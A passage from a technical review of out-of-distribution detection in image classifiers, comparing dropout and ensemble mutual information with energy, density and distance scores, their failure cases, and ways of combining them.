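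Limited room is only part of the explanation. In this example, if the two networks' sets of 50 classes didn't overlap, MI on the foreign image would rise to 0.69, the most two networks can produce, and expected entropy would stay the same. Xia and Bouganis also compared familiar and foreign images with the same expected entropy. For the OOD sets they plotted, MI had nearly the same distribution in both groups, although it was slightly higher on textures. So once they knew the networks' average uncertainty, they could learn little from disagreement about whether an image was foreign. MI also varied much less than expected entropy, which explains why predictive entropy, the sum of the two, performed almost the same as expected entropy alone.

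Deep ensembles still improved detection, and Xia and Bouganis explain this differently. They treat each network as a separate OOD detector. If the detectors make mistakes on different images, averaging their scores cancels some of them. Averaging reduced the mean FPR95 by 4.3 points for energy and 4.6 points for entropy. Replacing entropy with energy on a single network reduced it by 14.4 points, so the choice of score mattered more than adding networks.

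This argument may be weaker for dropout, because all the passes come from one trained network and are likely to make similar mistakes. With last-layer dropout, the average energy over the passes equals the ordinary energy minus the energy gap, which itself measures disagreement. A separate test is needed to show whether subtracting the gap helps or harms detection.

### Near classes and confident mistakes

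Energy's large lead over MI came mainly from the more distant OOD sets. On the set of ImageNet classes most similar to the training classes, AUROC was 77.9% for ensemble MI, 76.0% for single-network energy and 77.6% for average energy. Expected entropy scored higher than all three, at 79.8%. FPR95 was above 80% for every score, so none of them was reliable.

Mukhoti and colleagues also found that ensemble MI performed better than energy on near OOD sets. For each of five architectures, they trained ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, and compared the ensemble's MI with the energy of a single network. MI had the higher AUROC in all 15 comparisons that used CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet as the OOD set, and in 7 of the 10 that used SVHN. With Wide-ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, MI's AUROC was 2.4 to 2.8 points higher on all three OOD sets.

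MI uses four more networks than energy in that comparison. A fairer test would compare MI with the average energy from the same ensemble, which Mukhoti and colleagues didn't report. In Xia and Bouganis's experiment, averaging the energies added 1.6 points to the mean AUROC. A similar gain on CIFAR-10 would close more than half of the Wide-ResNet gap.

The two studies agree more clearly about ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because a classifier labelled them confidently. Xia and Bouganis report that MI did best there, and suggest that the individual networks were confident on these images and could therefore disagree strongly. With ensembles of three networks trained on ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues measured AUROCs of 55% to 58% for MI and 51% to 55% for single-network energy. MI scored higher for all three architectures, but both scores were close to chance.

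The ensemble results don't support a general ranking of MI and energy. MI did better when the networks made confident predictions on foreign images, and sometimes when those images resembled the training classes, but energy did better when every network's predictions were uncertain.

### Small training sets and expected logits

A variational network learns a probability distribution for its weights and draws new weights for each prediction. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) used 500 such draws to compute MI. They assumed that the weights vary independently, which simplifies the computation but ignores any relationships between them.

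They also averaged the logits over the draws and used the largest average as a score, with low values indicating OOD inputs. Energy is close to minus the largest logit, so this score should rank many inputs in much the same order as the energy of the averaged logits.

The OOD sets for MNIST were images of clothing, characters from 50 alphabets, Japanese characters and letters in various fonts. For CIFAR-10, they were SVHN, CIFAR-100, scenes and textures. The table shows the average AUROCs after training on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

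| Score | Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Ordinary | 73.3% | 90.5% |
| Largest logit | Ordinary | 50.4% | 90.7% |
| MI | Variational | 90.4% | 68.7% |
| Predictive entropy | Variational | 91.8% | 91.2% |
| Largest expected logit | Variational | 93.5% | 92.6% |
| Class-adjusted nearest neighbour | Variational | 93.8% | 90.9% |

The last score measures distances between vectors of averaged logits instead of features. It is the usual nearest-neighbour distance plus the distance to the nearest class, minus the average distance to the other classes. An input about equally close to several classes therefore gets a higher score.

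On MNIST, the ordinary network's largest logit was no better than chance at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, while the variational network's largest expected logit worked well. The ordinary network was also less accurate (88.3% compared with 95.2%). With 5,000 training images, the accuracies were similar (97.0% and 97.9%), but the average AUROC was still 76.1% for the largest logit and 96.4% for the largest expected logit. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain the advantage, which could come from variational training as much as from averaging the logits.

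MI did well on MNIST and badly on CIFAR-10, a difference Raina and Schmah attribute to the prior. The prior for each weight was a mixture of two Gaussians for MNIST and a single Gaussian for CIFAR-10, where the method also used weights from a network pretrained on ImageNet. They argue that more flexible priors with several peaks let the model represent epistemic uncertainty better, which makes MI more reliable.

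The problem with this explanation is that the MNIST mixture has only one peak, because both of its Gaussians had a mean of zero, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. The mixture has a sharper centre and heavier tails than a single Gaussian. Whichever prior they used, Raina and Schmah also approximated the posterior with independent Gaussians, so the approximation has only one peak too.

The two experiments also don't isolate the effect of the prior, because they used different images and networks. The MNIST network was a small LeNet-5 trained from scratch, and the CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet-18 that started from ImageNet weights. Retraining the CIFAR-10 network with only its prior changed would test the effect directly.

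The mechanism that Xia and Bouganis found in deep ensembles may be a better explanation. On CIFAR-10, predictive entropy from the same 500 draws had an average AUROC of 91.2%, so the draws contained a strong OOD signal. MI is predictive entropy minus expected entropy, and most of the signal must have been in the expected entropy.

The results for textures are consistent with this. Predictive entropy had an AUROC of 96.9%, but MI had only 56.4%. With OOD as the positive class, an MI threshold that caught 95% of the textures also flagged 54.9% of the CIFAR-10 images (the FPR95). These two MI figures imply that a random texture had a higher MI than a random flagged CIFAR-10 image only 21% to 25% of the time. Textures therefore seem to have had a moderate MI, above that of the most clear-cut CIFAR-10 images but below that of many others. One would expect this if most draws gave similarly uncertain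 predictions for a texture.

### How training changes distance scores

Distance scores varied even more between experiments than MI did. On Ray's ordinary network, the Mahalanobis score was the worst in the table, and the nearest-neighbour score was the best on average. Both used the same features, so the difference must come from how they measured distance. In initial experiments, Ray found that a single direction accounted for 54.9% of the variance in the features. Ray's new detector, GOEN, scales each feature vector to a length of 1 before computing Mahalanobis distances.

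GOEN averaged an AUROC of 94.8%, but it changes much more than the scaling. It combines features from an early and a late layer, then passes the Mahalanobis distance, the cosine similarity to the nearest class mean and the entropy to a small network. Ray trained the network to separate CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images and noise. The test images were different, but two of the three OOD test sets were of kinds used in training. This probably mattered little for SVHN, because a version trained with noise as the only OOD data reached an AUROC of 92.2% on it, compared with 91.6% for the default version.

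The feature density of Mukhoti and colleagues shows more directly how training and scoring interact. They used spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can magnify differences between its inputs, to keep the features informative. In their main results, they compared the density of a network trained this way with the energy of one trained without it. Their additional experiments also include the missing combinations. These are the AUROCs for Wide-ResNets trained on CIFAR-100:

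| Spectral normalisation | Score | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Energy | 78.0% | 81.3% |
| No | Feature density | 87.5% | 78.1% |
| Yes | Energy | 86.4% | 82.5% |
| Yes | Feature density | 87.5% | 83.1% |

The main results suggest that feature density beats energy by 9.5 points on SVHN, but the difference is only 1.1 points when both scores come from the network with spectral normalisation. Without spectral normalisation, density is far ahead on SVHN but behind energy on Tiny ImageNet. The choice between the two scores therefore depends on the training method.

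For networks trained on CIFAR-10, density still beat energy by 1.6 to 3.6 points when both networks had spectral normalisation. It also roughly matched the MI of an ordinary five-network ensemble while using only one network, with an AUROC on SVHN of 97.9% against the ensemble's 97.2%. But on CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, density did slightly worse than energy on both OOD sets. VGG-16 lacks residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and may help preserve differences between images.

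Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier likewise found that the best score depended on the network. With VGG-13 networks, energy and the largest logit were regularly among the best scores for near OOD sets, while scores based on distances or angles in feature space more often did best on more distant sets. With a fine-tuned vision transformer, one of the most consistent scores was based on the size of the gradients in the last layer.

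They explain this by neural collapse, a state that networks can approach late in training. In this state, the features of each class cluster tightly around their mean, and the weights for that class point in the same direction as the mean. A VGG-13 trained on Tiny ImageNet came close to neural collapse, so an input's angle to the nearest class direction was informative. The transformer was further from it.

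However, tighter classes don't always help. When Ray added a loss that pulls features towards the centre of their class, GOEN's average AUROC fell from 94.8% to 93.7%. Ray suggests that overly tight clusters distort the covariance that the Mahalanobis score relies on. This is weak evidence that compact classes are harmful, because the comparison used one seed and the drop was not much larger than the variation between seeds.

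### Results by source of randomness

The AUROC and FPR95 figures in this table are averages over each study's own OOD sets, so they are comparable only within a study.

| Study | Source of randomness | Score | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | Dropout, 20 passes | MI | CIFAR-10 | AUROC 87.3% |
| Ray | None | Energy | CIFAR-10 | AUROC 88.0% |
| Ray | None | Nearest neighbour | CIFAR-10 | AUROC 89.7% |
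| Ray | None | Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | AUROC 67.9% |
| Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier | Dropout, 50 passes | Best of many, MI not listed | CIFAR-10 | Better than without dropout on 1 of 8 OOD sets |
| Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier | Dropout, 50 passes | Best of many, MI not listed | Tiny ImageNet | Better than without dropout on 8 of 8 OOD sets |
| Xia and Bouganis | Deep ensemble, 5 networks | MI | ImageNet-200 | FPR95 78.8% |
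| Xia and Bouganis | None | Energy | ImageNet-200 | FPR95 47.7% |
| Xia and Bouganis | Deep ensemble, 5 networks | Average energy | ImageNet-200 | FPR95 43.4% |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | Deep ensemble, 5 networks | MI | CIFAR-10 | AUROC 93.1% |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | None | Energy | CIFAR-10 | AUROC 90.5% |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | None | Feature density, with spectral normalisation | CIFAR-10 | AUROC 93.4% |
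| Raina and Schmah | Variational, 500 draws | MI | MNIST, 1,000 images | AUROC 90.4% |
| Raina and Schmah | Variational, 500 draws | Largest expected logit | MNIST, 1,000 images | AUROC 93.5% |
| Raina and Schmah | Variational, 500 draws | MI | CIFAR-10, 5,000 images | AUROC 68.7% |
| Raina and Schmah | Variational, 500 draws | Largest expected logit | CIFAR-10, 5,000 images | AUROC 92.6% |

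## Inputs on which the scores conflict or fail together

Two detectors with the same AUROC can miss different images. Mutual information and energy conflict on an out-of-distribution input when only one of them is high. When both are low, neither score flags the input.

### Confident passes that choose different classes

Mutual information is high and average energy is low when every pass gives some class a large logit but the top class differs between passes. With dropout, this requires an image with strong features for at least two classes, so that the mask determines which class gets the largest logit.

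A single dropout pass is a poor guide to an input on which the passes disagree. Predictive entropy, the entropy of the averaged prediction, is the sum of mutual information (MI) and expected entropy, the average entropy of the individual passes. If two inputs have the same predictive entropy, the one with higher MI must have lower expected entropy, so at least one pass is more confident about it than about the other input. Mukhoti and colleagues prove a general version of this for deep ensembles, and the same reasoning applies to dropout passes.

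ImageNet-O comes closest to a real test because its images are confidently misclassified. Mukhoti and colleagues computed mutual information (MI) and predictive entropy from the same three-network ensembles, and MI's AUROC was 4.3 to 6.2 points higher, depending on the architecture. Schweighofer and colleagues had found a similar difference of about five points with last-layer dropout. On these images, disagreement therefore adds information that overall uncertainty does not capture.

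Many ImageNet-O images don't have low energy. For the networks that Xia and Bouganis trained on 200 ImageNet classes, single-network energy had an AUROC of 77.1%, so a random ImageNet-O image had higher energy than a random familiar image about three times in four. Their ensemble's mutual information (MI) did best on this set, but that doesn't show how many images combined high MI with low energy. Xia and Bouganis compare the result with an earlier finding in machine translation, where disagreement between models revealed inputs that the models had confidently copied instead of translating.

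A user can recognise this case by checking which class each pass chooses. Two or more classes should each be chosen in a sizeable share of the passes, and each pass should give its chosen class a high probability. An in-distribution photograph of a cat and a dog might produce the same pattern, so the pattern suggests a conflict between known classes but doesn't prove that the input is out-of-distribution.

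### Remote inputs in ReLU networks

Energy can also be low very far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the softmax confidence of a ReLU network tends to 1 as almost any input is scaled up without limit.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. An input $x$ that moves straight outwards from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, its logits are

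$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha v_k + a_k$$

where $\alpha$ is the multiplier, $v_k$ is the slope for class $k$ in that direction and $a_k$ is a constant. The class with the largest slope pulls further and further ahead, so its probability tends to 1. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical linear functions in a region, which Hein and colleagues call a very weak condition.

The theorem is about confidence, but the same formula determines the energy. Far from the origin, the energy is close to minus the largest logit. The energy falls without limit if the largest slope is positive and rises without limit if every slope is negative. The table shows both cases for two classes, with the constants set to zero.

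| Slopes | Confidence, $\alpha = 1$ | Energy, $\alpha = 1$ | Confidence, $\alpha = 10$ | Energy, $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.73 | −2.31 | 1.00 | −20.00 |
| −1 and −2 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

Energy could in principle flag a remote input that softmax confidence accepts. Ordinary training makes this unlikely because it tends to keep the sum of the last layer's class weights near zero. If the sum is exactly zero, the rates at which the logits change as the input moves away from the training data also average to zero, so the largest rate is positive unless all are zero. When it is positive, the input will eventually look more familiar by its energy score the further away it moves.

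Dropout doesn't prevent this. A ReLU network with some units switched off is still a ReLU network, so each pass normally ends up giving almost all the probability to one class. MI then approaches the entropy of the votes, as it does with growing features, and that entropy may be high or zero. A remote input can therefore have low energy with either high or low MI.

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion for ensembles and variational networks. It shows that, under mild assumptions, the usual uncertainty measures settle at a fixed level as a single input feature grows without limit. That level needn't be low, and the paper discusses decision boundaries as exceptions. Mutual information therefore stops responding to distance, so an input a thousand times further away may score no higher.

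These results matter more for tables of measurements, such as hospital records, than for images. A wrong unit can make a measurement a thousand times too large, whereas pixel values have a fixed range, as Hein and colleagues point out. The simplest way to recognise such an input is to compare its values with the range in the training data before running the network. An energy far below any training energy is also suspicious, although the usual threshold would accept it.

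The problem comes from the architecture. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose units respond to closeness to stored points, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. For ReLU networks, they propose training the network to give equal class probabilities on noise images and on the nearby images it classifies most confidently. This reduced confidence on noise and on images from unrelated datasets, but the logits still grow as inputs move arbitrarily far from the data.

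### Weak or uncertain responses in every pass

MI is low and energy is high when all passes give similar predictions from small logits. This can happen because the image has few of the features the network uses, or because every pass divides the probability between the same classes.

The two scores may conflict on the house number image that Liu and colleagues gave to a CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier's confidence was high, but the image's energy was well above that of the in-distribution image. They didn't run dropout, so the image's mutual information (MI) is unknown, but it would have been low if the average prediction over dropout passes had been equally confident.

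Xia and Bouganis tested deep ensembles on whole datasets. On Caltech-45, a set of everyday objects from other classes, FPR95 was 79.4% for MI and 48.2% for average energy. On Openimage-O, a set of web photographs, it was 78.4% for MI and 57.4% for average energy. The closest evidence for dropout itself is Smith and Gal's map of the digit classifier. It had large regions where the passes were uncertain in the same way and MI stayed low, but they didn't compute energy there.

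You can recognise this case from the dropout passes because expected entropy will be close to predictive entropy, and the largest logits will be smaller than usual for familiar inputs.

### New objects and ambiguous familiar inputs

An ambiguous familiar input can produce the same combination of scores. Suppose a ten-class classifier has an average logit of zero for every input and gives the same logits in every pass, so that MI is zero throughout:

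| Input | Logits | Largest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear familiar image | 9, and nine of −1 | 1.00 | −9.00 |
| Ambiguous familiar image | 4, 4, and eight of −1 | 0.49 | −4.72 |
| New object | 4.5, and nine of −0.5 | 0.94 | −4.56 |

A threshold that flags the new object with some margin will also flag the ambiguous image. In this example, the two can be distinguished by their class probabilities, because the model divides the ambiguous image's probability between two classes. It might do the same for a different new object, so the pattern isn't conclusive.

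Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ambiguous ImageNet photographs, those with more than one valid label, and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, whose classes don't overlap in meaning with the thousand training classes. Logit-based scores, among which they include energy, separated the two sets with an AUROC of only around 60%.

Mutual information may have this problem too. ImageNet labels each training photograph with only one class, so when several labels are valid, different dropout passes may confidently predict different ones, as they might for an ambiguous digit.

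A network's features can help separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. When the training data included ambiguous digits, Mukhoti and colleagues found that feature density was similar for clear and ambiguous digits but different for out-of-distribution images of clothing. They therefore use density to decide whether an image is familiar, and trust softmax entropy as a measure of ambiguity only for familiar images. This worked with a ResNet-18 trained with spectral normalisation, but not with LeNet or VGG-16. They also warn that distance to the nearest class centre can be misleading, because an ambiguous image may lie between two centres and look far from both.

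### Foreign inputs with the features of a known class

In feature collapse, the network gives out-of-distribution inputs nearly the same features as in-distribution ones. If an in-distribution image $x$ and an out-of-distribution image $x'$ have equal features, $h(x) = h(x')$, a forward pass without dropout gives both the same logits and therefore the same energy. Dropout after the feature layer also gives both the same distribution of predictions, because the random masks don't depend on the input. Their mutual information (MI) scores therefore differ only by sampling error, and more passes or a different drop rate can't separate the two images.

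Nearly equal features have nearly the same effect on energy. If $w_k$ is the weight vector of class $k$, then

$$|E(x') - E(x)| \le \max_k \|w_k\| \cdot \|h(x') - h(x)\|$$

If the weight vectors have length at most 2 and the two images' features are 0.1 apart, their energies differ by at most 0.2. Dropout in earlier layers can help only if the images' features still differ where the masks act.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they used dogs as the OOD class, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. Any feature that separates animals from vehicles was enough to identify cats, so the network did not need to learn how dogs differ from cats. A small network trained to tell automobiles from trucks also labelled dogs as trucks, with the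 same range of confidence as for real trucks.

They didn't compute dropout MI for either network. Dropout might have produced some disagreement about the dogs, but it would have produced about as much about the known class, because the masks came only after the overlapping features. Separately trained networks may not help either. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) points out that all members of an ensemble can make the same confident mistake.

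Both scores have ordinary values under feature collapse, so neither can reveal it. Recognising it requires examples of the foreign class. Li and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate familiar from foreign features and measure its AUROC on new images. An AUROC close to 50% means the features contain little usable difference. If it is close to 100% but the energy score performs poorly, the features contain a usable difference that the energy score doesn't use.

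They call this classifier's shortfall an irreducible error and report that it was still above 5% on ImageNet-OOD for a very large vision transformer. "Irreducible" is somewhat too strong, because a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports the second pattern for a method related to dropout. The method switches off random attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions, and records how the internal representation changes over 25 masks. Across 19 settings, a classifier trained with OOD labels identified OOD inputs from these changes with AUROCs of 87% to 100%. Detectors without those labels did worse, and the perturbation-based one did not meaningfully improve on the Mahalanobis score. The result shows that random masks can produce a useful signal that a fixed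 formula fails to extract, though it isn't a test of MI.

An error in the test set can look like a failure of the scores. Balachandran measured an AUROC of 32.6% for a document classifier because the supposed OOD class, memos, had been in the training data. Retraining the model without memos raised the AUROC to 91.1%.

The usual remedy for feature collapse is to train or design the network so that distances between features reflect distances between inputs:

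$$K_L\, d(x, x') \le \|h(x) - h(x')\| \le K_U\, d(x, x')$$

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* explains that the lower limit keeps different inputs from having the same features, and the upper limit keeps the features from changing too abruptly. Mukhoti and colleagues encourage both with residual connections and spectral normalisation.

However, moving a photograph slightly to one side can change many pixels without changing its class. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that these constraints reduced feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. But forcing a digit classifier to keep information about colour made it worse at detecting coloured digits as OOD, so keeping more information helps only if the score can use it.

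### Outliers unlike the training outliers

An energy score trained with outliers can fail on an out-of-distribution input that resembles the known classes more than it resembles the training outliers. The earlier formula shows that the ideal score then classifies the input as in-distribution, even if it is rare in both groups.

Li and colleagues show the same problem with a different training method. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, plus an "other" class of cups and skyscrapers. It put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice. Like trained energy, the method learns a boundary between the known classes and one particular collection of outliers.

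In a test on CIFAR-10 with outliers from Tiny ImageNet, Outlier Exposure improved detection on most of the OOD sets but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from the outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes with an altered appearance. Trained energy may reduce accuracy less, since it can raise the energy without changing the class probabilities, but the experiment didn't include it.

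The most direct evidence on trained energy scores still comes from Bitterwolf and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 network detected CIFAR-100 images less well after training with outliers from OpenImages. A developer can check for this weakness by leaving whole categories of outliers out of training and testing on them. Someone who knows which scores a system uses can design inputs to defeat either score.

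### Whether classifiers answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues attribute such failures to treating uncertainty about the known labels as evidence about where an input came from. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input came from another distribution depends on how common such inputs are in that distribution relative to the familiar one, and training only on familiar data gives a classifier no information about the other distribution.

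They make the same objection to density and illustrate it with one input variable. Familiar values come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD values from one with mean 2 and variance 1. Using the true density of the familiar values flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Flagging only large positive values gives 92.1%. The second rule is better because the OOD values tend to lie on one side, but the familiar data doesn't reveal which side.

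One argument against using epistemic uncertainty to detect OOD inputs is that, with unlimited in-distribution training data, the posterior collapses to a single model and mutual information falls to zero on every input, including OOD inputs. Consistent with this, in an experiment with a Bayesian last layer on fixed features, detection got worse as the training set grew.

This argument is stronger for a last layer than for a whole network. Many different networks could agree on all familiar inputs and still disagree elsewhere, and more familiar data would not rule any of them out. In one sense, the argument also doesn't apply to dropout with a fixed rate, because its spread needn't shrink with more data, but Osband and colleagues had criticised that property.

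Li and colleagues report that failures were common across 14 ImageNet models and three OOD sets. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, logit-based scores wrongly accepted over 60% of OOD images on average. On striped textures, these scores performed close to chance.

Their language experiment is less convincing. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs based on image captions, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had an energy FPR95 of 95.0%, which is no better than chance. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so a user may well want the model to accept these inputs. Li and colleagues themselves say that models should often handle a change of style instead of flagging it.

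No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared. Balachandran describes *Decodable but Not Detectable* as complementary, because correcting the data could remove the error in the document test, while Li and colleagues describe a limit that remains on clean data. The large gap between the classifiers with OOD labels and the detectors without them supports their position.

The argument rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that the scores are useless for every application. Li and colleagues accept that the scores sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, and that pre-training on many classes generally helps. Energy can detect foreign images that produce weak features, and dropout can detect some that produce conflicting ones. The training data alone isn't enough to determine whether the foreign inputs in a particular application will produce such features.

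### Whether the two scores miss the same inputs

No published study seems to report the rank correlation between dropout MI and energy, or how often the two scores miss the same OOD inputs. Results for deep ensembles don't supply these figures either, because Xia and Bouganis plotted ensemble MI against expected entropy, not energy.

The separate error rates of the two scores only set limits on how often both miss the same image. If MI misses 60% of the OOD images and energy misses 50%, both miss between 10% and 50% of them. The overlap would be 30% if the errors were independent, but there is little reason to assume this, since feature collapse affects both scores.

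Even scores based on different information can share many errors. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised softmax confidence score. The sum improved detection of textures for some models but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

Measuring how often mutual information (MI) and energy miss the same OOD images would be simple. Both scores should come from the same dropout network, with each threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar images. The useful figures are the shares of OOD images that both scores miss, that only MI misses and that only energy misses. Any rank correlation should be calculated separately for familiar and OOD images, because two scores that both separate the groups will be correlated in the pooled data even if they are unrelated within each group.

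## Ways to combine disagreement and energy

Mutual information (MI) and energy respond to different properties of the logits, so a detector that uses both could catch inputs that one score alone would miss. It could also raise more false alarms, or do worse than the better score because the other one mostly adds noise. Four designs are possible:

| Design | Network runs per input | Data needed to set it up |
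|---|---|---|
| Average over passes | $T$ dropout passes | ID inputs |
| Flag if either score is high | $T$ passes and one ordinary pass | ID inputs |
| Fit a classifier to several scores | $T$ passes and one ordinary pass | ID inputs and example outliers |
| Give each score a different job | One ordinary pass, then $T$ passes for accepted inputs | ID inputs |

With last-layer dropout, only the last layer has to run $T$ times.

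### Averaging energies or logits

A detector can compute the energy of each pass and average the results, or average the logits first:

$$\bar E = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} E_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad E(\bar f) = -\log\sum_k e^{\bar f_k}$$

Averaging the energies over several dropout passes reduces the noise from the random masks. If an input's energy has a standard deviation of 2 across masks, the average of 20 passes has a standard deviation of 0.45. But an ordinary pass without dropout doesn't have this noise in the first place. Average energy improved detection in Xia and Bouganis's deep ensembles, but dropout passes are more likely than ensemble members to make the same mistakes.

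Averaging the logits also reduces noise and adds a disagreement term, the energy gap, to the score. But with last-layer dropout, one ordinary pass already gives this score, so extra passes can help only when dropout also acts in earlier layers. Raina and Schmah got good results with averaged logits, but they used variational networks, so their results don't show whether averaging helps with dropout.

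Average energy leaves out the gap, so it doesn't use disagreement as an alarm. A designer can change this by adding the gap $G$ with a weight $\lambda$:

$$S_\lambda = \bar E + \lambda G$$

A weight of 0 gives the average energy, and a weight of 1 gives the energy of the averaged logits. Only a weight above 1 makes disagreement count for more than it does in the ordinary energy.

Suppose two dropout passes give logits of (6, 0) and (0, 6) for one input, and (4, 0) both times for another. With $\lambda = 0$, the scores are −6.00 and −4.02, so the second input looks more foreign even though its passes agree. With $\lambda = 1$, the first score rises to −3.69 while the second stays at −4.02, which reverses the order. With $\lambda = 2$, the first score rises to −1.38 and the second is still unchanged. We can use ID data to set the threshold for any of these scores, but not to find which weight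 detects foreign inputs best.

### The variance of energy across passes

Another option is to measure how much the energy varies between passes. For small differences, this variance has a simple relation to MI. Let $p$ be the probabilities from the averaged logits and $C$ the covariance matrix of the logits across passes. The first-order term in the earlier expansion of the energy gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(E_t) \approx p^\top C p$$

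The expansion of MI contains the same term with a minus sign. Adding the two therefore leaves only the variances of the individual logits:

$$\sum_k p_k\,\mathrm{Var}(f_k) \approx \mathrm{Var}(E_t) + 2\,\mathrm{MI}$$

The left side is the average variance of the logits, weighted by the class probabilities. Energy variance is the part due to shifts in the overall level of the logits, and MI reflects the part due to changes in the probabilities. For example, two passes with logits (6, 0) and (2, −4) have an energy variance of 4 and an MI of 0, while two passes with logits (6, 0) and (0, 6) have an energy variance of 0 and an MI of 0.676.

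Energy variance therefore contains information that MI discards, but that information may not help detection. When the network is confident, energy variance is close to the variance of the largest logit. With last-layer dropout, doubling the feature values quadruples that variance. Familiar inputs often have larger feature values than unfamiliar ones, so their energy variance may also be higher.

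Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks*, found this pattern in a related measure. They trained a small dropout network on MNIST for ten epochs and measured the Euclidean distance between its last-layer outputs in different passes. The outputs were less spread out for notMNIST, a set of letters in various fonts, than for the digits. The spread also had almost the same relation to the length of the logit vector in both datasets, so it added little information beyond the length. After 100 epochs the letters had the greater spread, but the two groups still overlapped considerably.

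A detector that treats high energy variance as a sign that an input is out-of-distribution could therefore score familiar inputs above out-of-distribution ones. Dividing the standard deviation of the energy by the size of the logits would remove much of the dependence on feature size. This ratio would need to be tested on data to see whether it separates the two kinds of input.

### Flagging an input if either score is high

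The simplest way to use disagreement and energy as separate alarms is to flag an input if

$$\mathrm{MI}(x) > t_M \quad \text{or} \quad E(x) > t_E$$

This rule can catch both the foreign inputs that split the passes and those that produce weak logits. But it also collects the false alarms of both tests. If each threshold flags 5% of familiar inputs, the combined rate depends on how often the two tests flag the same ones:

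| Relation between the false alarms | Combined false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Both tests flag the same inputs | 5% |
| The tests are independent | $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$ |
| The tests never flag the same input | 10% |

If the two tests are independent, each can have a rate of $1-\sqrt{0.95} = 2.53\%$ for a combined rate of 5%. A rate of 2.5% each keeps the combined rate at or below 5% even if the tests are dependent. Setting each test's threshold at the 97.5th percentile of its scores on familiar inputs gives this rate.

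The 2.5% rule is stricter than necessary when the false alarms overlap. Suppose each test flags 250 of 10,000 familiar validation images, with 80 images in common. The rule then flags 420 images, or 4.2%. If looser thresholds make each test flag 300 images, with 100 in common, the combined rate is exactly 5%.

A detector can find such thresholds automatically. It replaces each score with its percentile among the familiar validation images, keeps the larger of the two percentiles, and flags the 5% of images with the highest results. This uses the real overlap between the scores, so it doesn't require assuming they are independent. The rate is still an estimate. With 1,000 validation images, sampling error alone could put the true rate between about 3.6% and 6.4%, and with 10,000, between about 4.6% and 5.4%.

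The stricter thresholds also make each test miss more out-of-distribution inputs. Suppose energy alone catches 50% of them at a 5% false alarm rate. After the thresholds are reset, energy catches 42% and MI catches 30%. If both tests catch the same 20% of these inputs, the combined rule catches 52%, slightly more than energy alone did. If the overlap is 25%, the rule catches 47%, which is less than energy alone caught at its original threshold.

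*Augmenting Monte Carlo Dropout Classification Models with Unsupervised Learning Tasks* (Jin, Tan and colleagues, 2019) used an either-or rule to detect faults, though not with MI or energy. Its dropout classifier computed an anomaly score for each class from the mean and spread of the passes, and flagged an input if any score passed its threshold. In one experiment, the digit 0 was normal and four other digits were faults. Assuming five independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate each would have greatly overestimated the combined rate, predicting 22.6% when the classifier flagged only 5.4% of normal images. Either the alarms overlapped almost completely or the thresholds were set with the combination in mind.

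Jin and colleagues also trained a version of the classifier to reconstruct normal inputs. On sensor data from a cooling system, this raised detection of one unseen type of fault from 13.3% to 99.9%, with the same rule and a similar false alarm rate. Changing the training can therefore matter far more than how the scores are combined.

### Fitting a classifier to several scores

Instead of choosing a rule by hand, a developer can collect some foreign inputs and train a small classifier to recognise them from their scores. Logistic regression, for example, learns a weight $w_i$ for each score $s_i$ and a constant $a$:

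$$P(\text{OOD}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + \sum_i w_i s_i)}}$$

Nguyen and colleagues tested this approach on dropout networks. They ran 32 passes with a dropout rate of 0.1 and computed three standard scores: MI, predictive entropy and the largest averaged probability. They added one number per layer, the largest cosine distance between any two of the 32 representations of the input in that layer. Cosine distance ignores vector length, which avoids the problem they had found with Euclidean distance.

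They combined the scores with logistic regression or a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. The table shows some of the random forest's AUROCs. They trained the forest on 1,000 familiar and 1,000 foreign examples in the digit experiment, and on 100 of each in the other experiments.

| Familiar data | Foreign examples for training | Foreign test data | Three standard scores | With angles added |
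|---|---|---|---|---|
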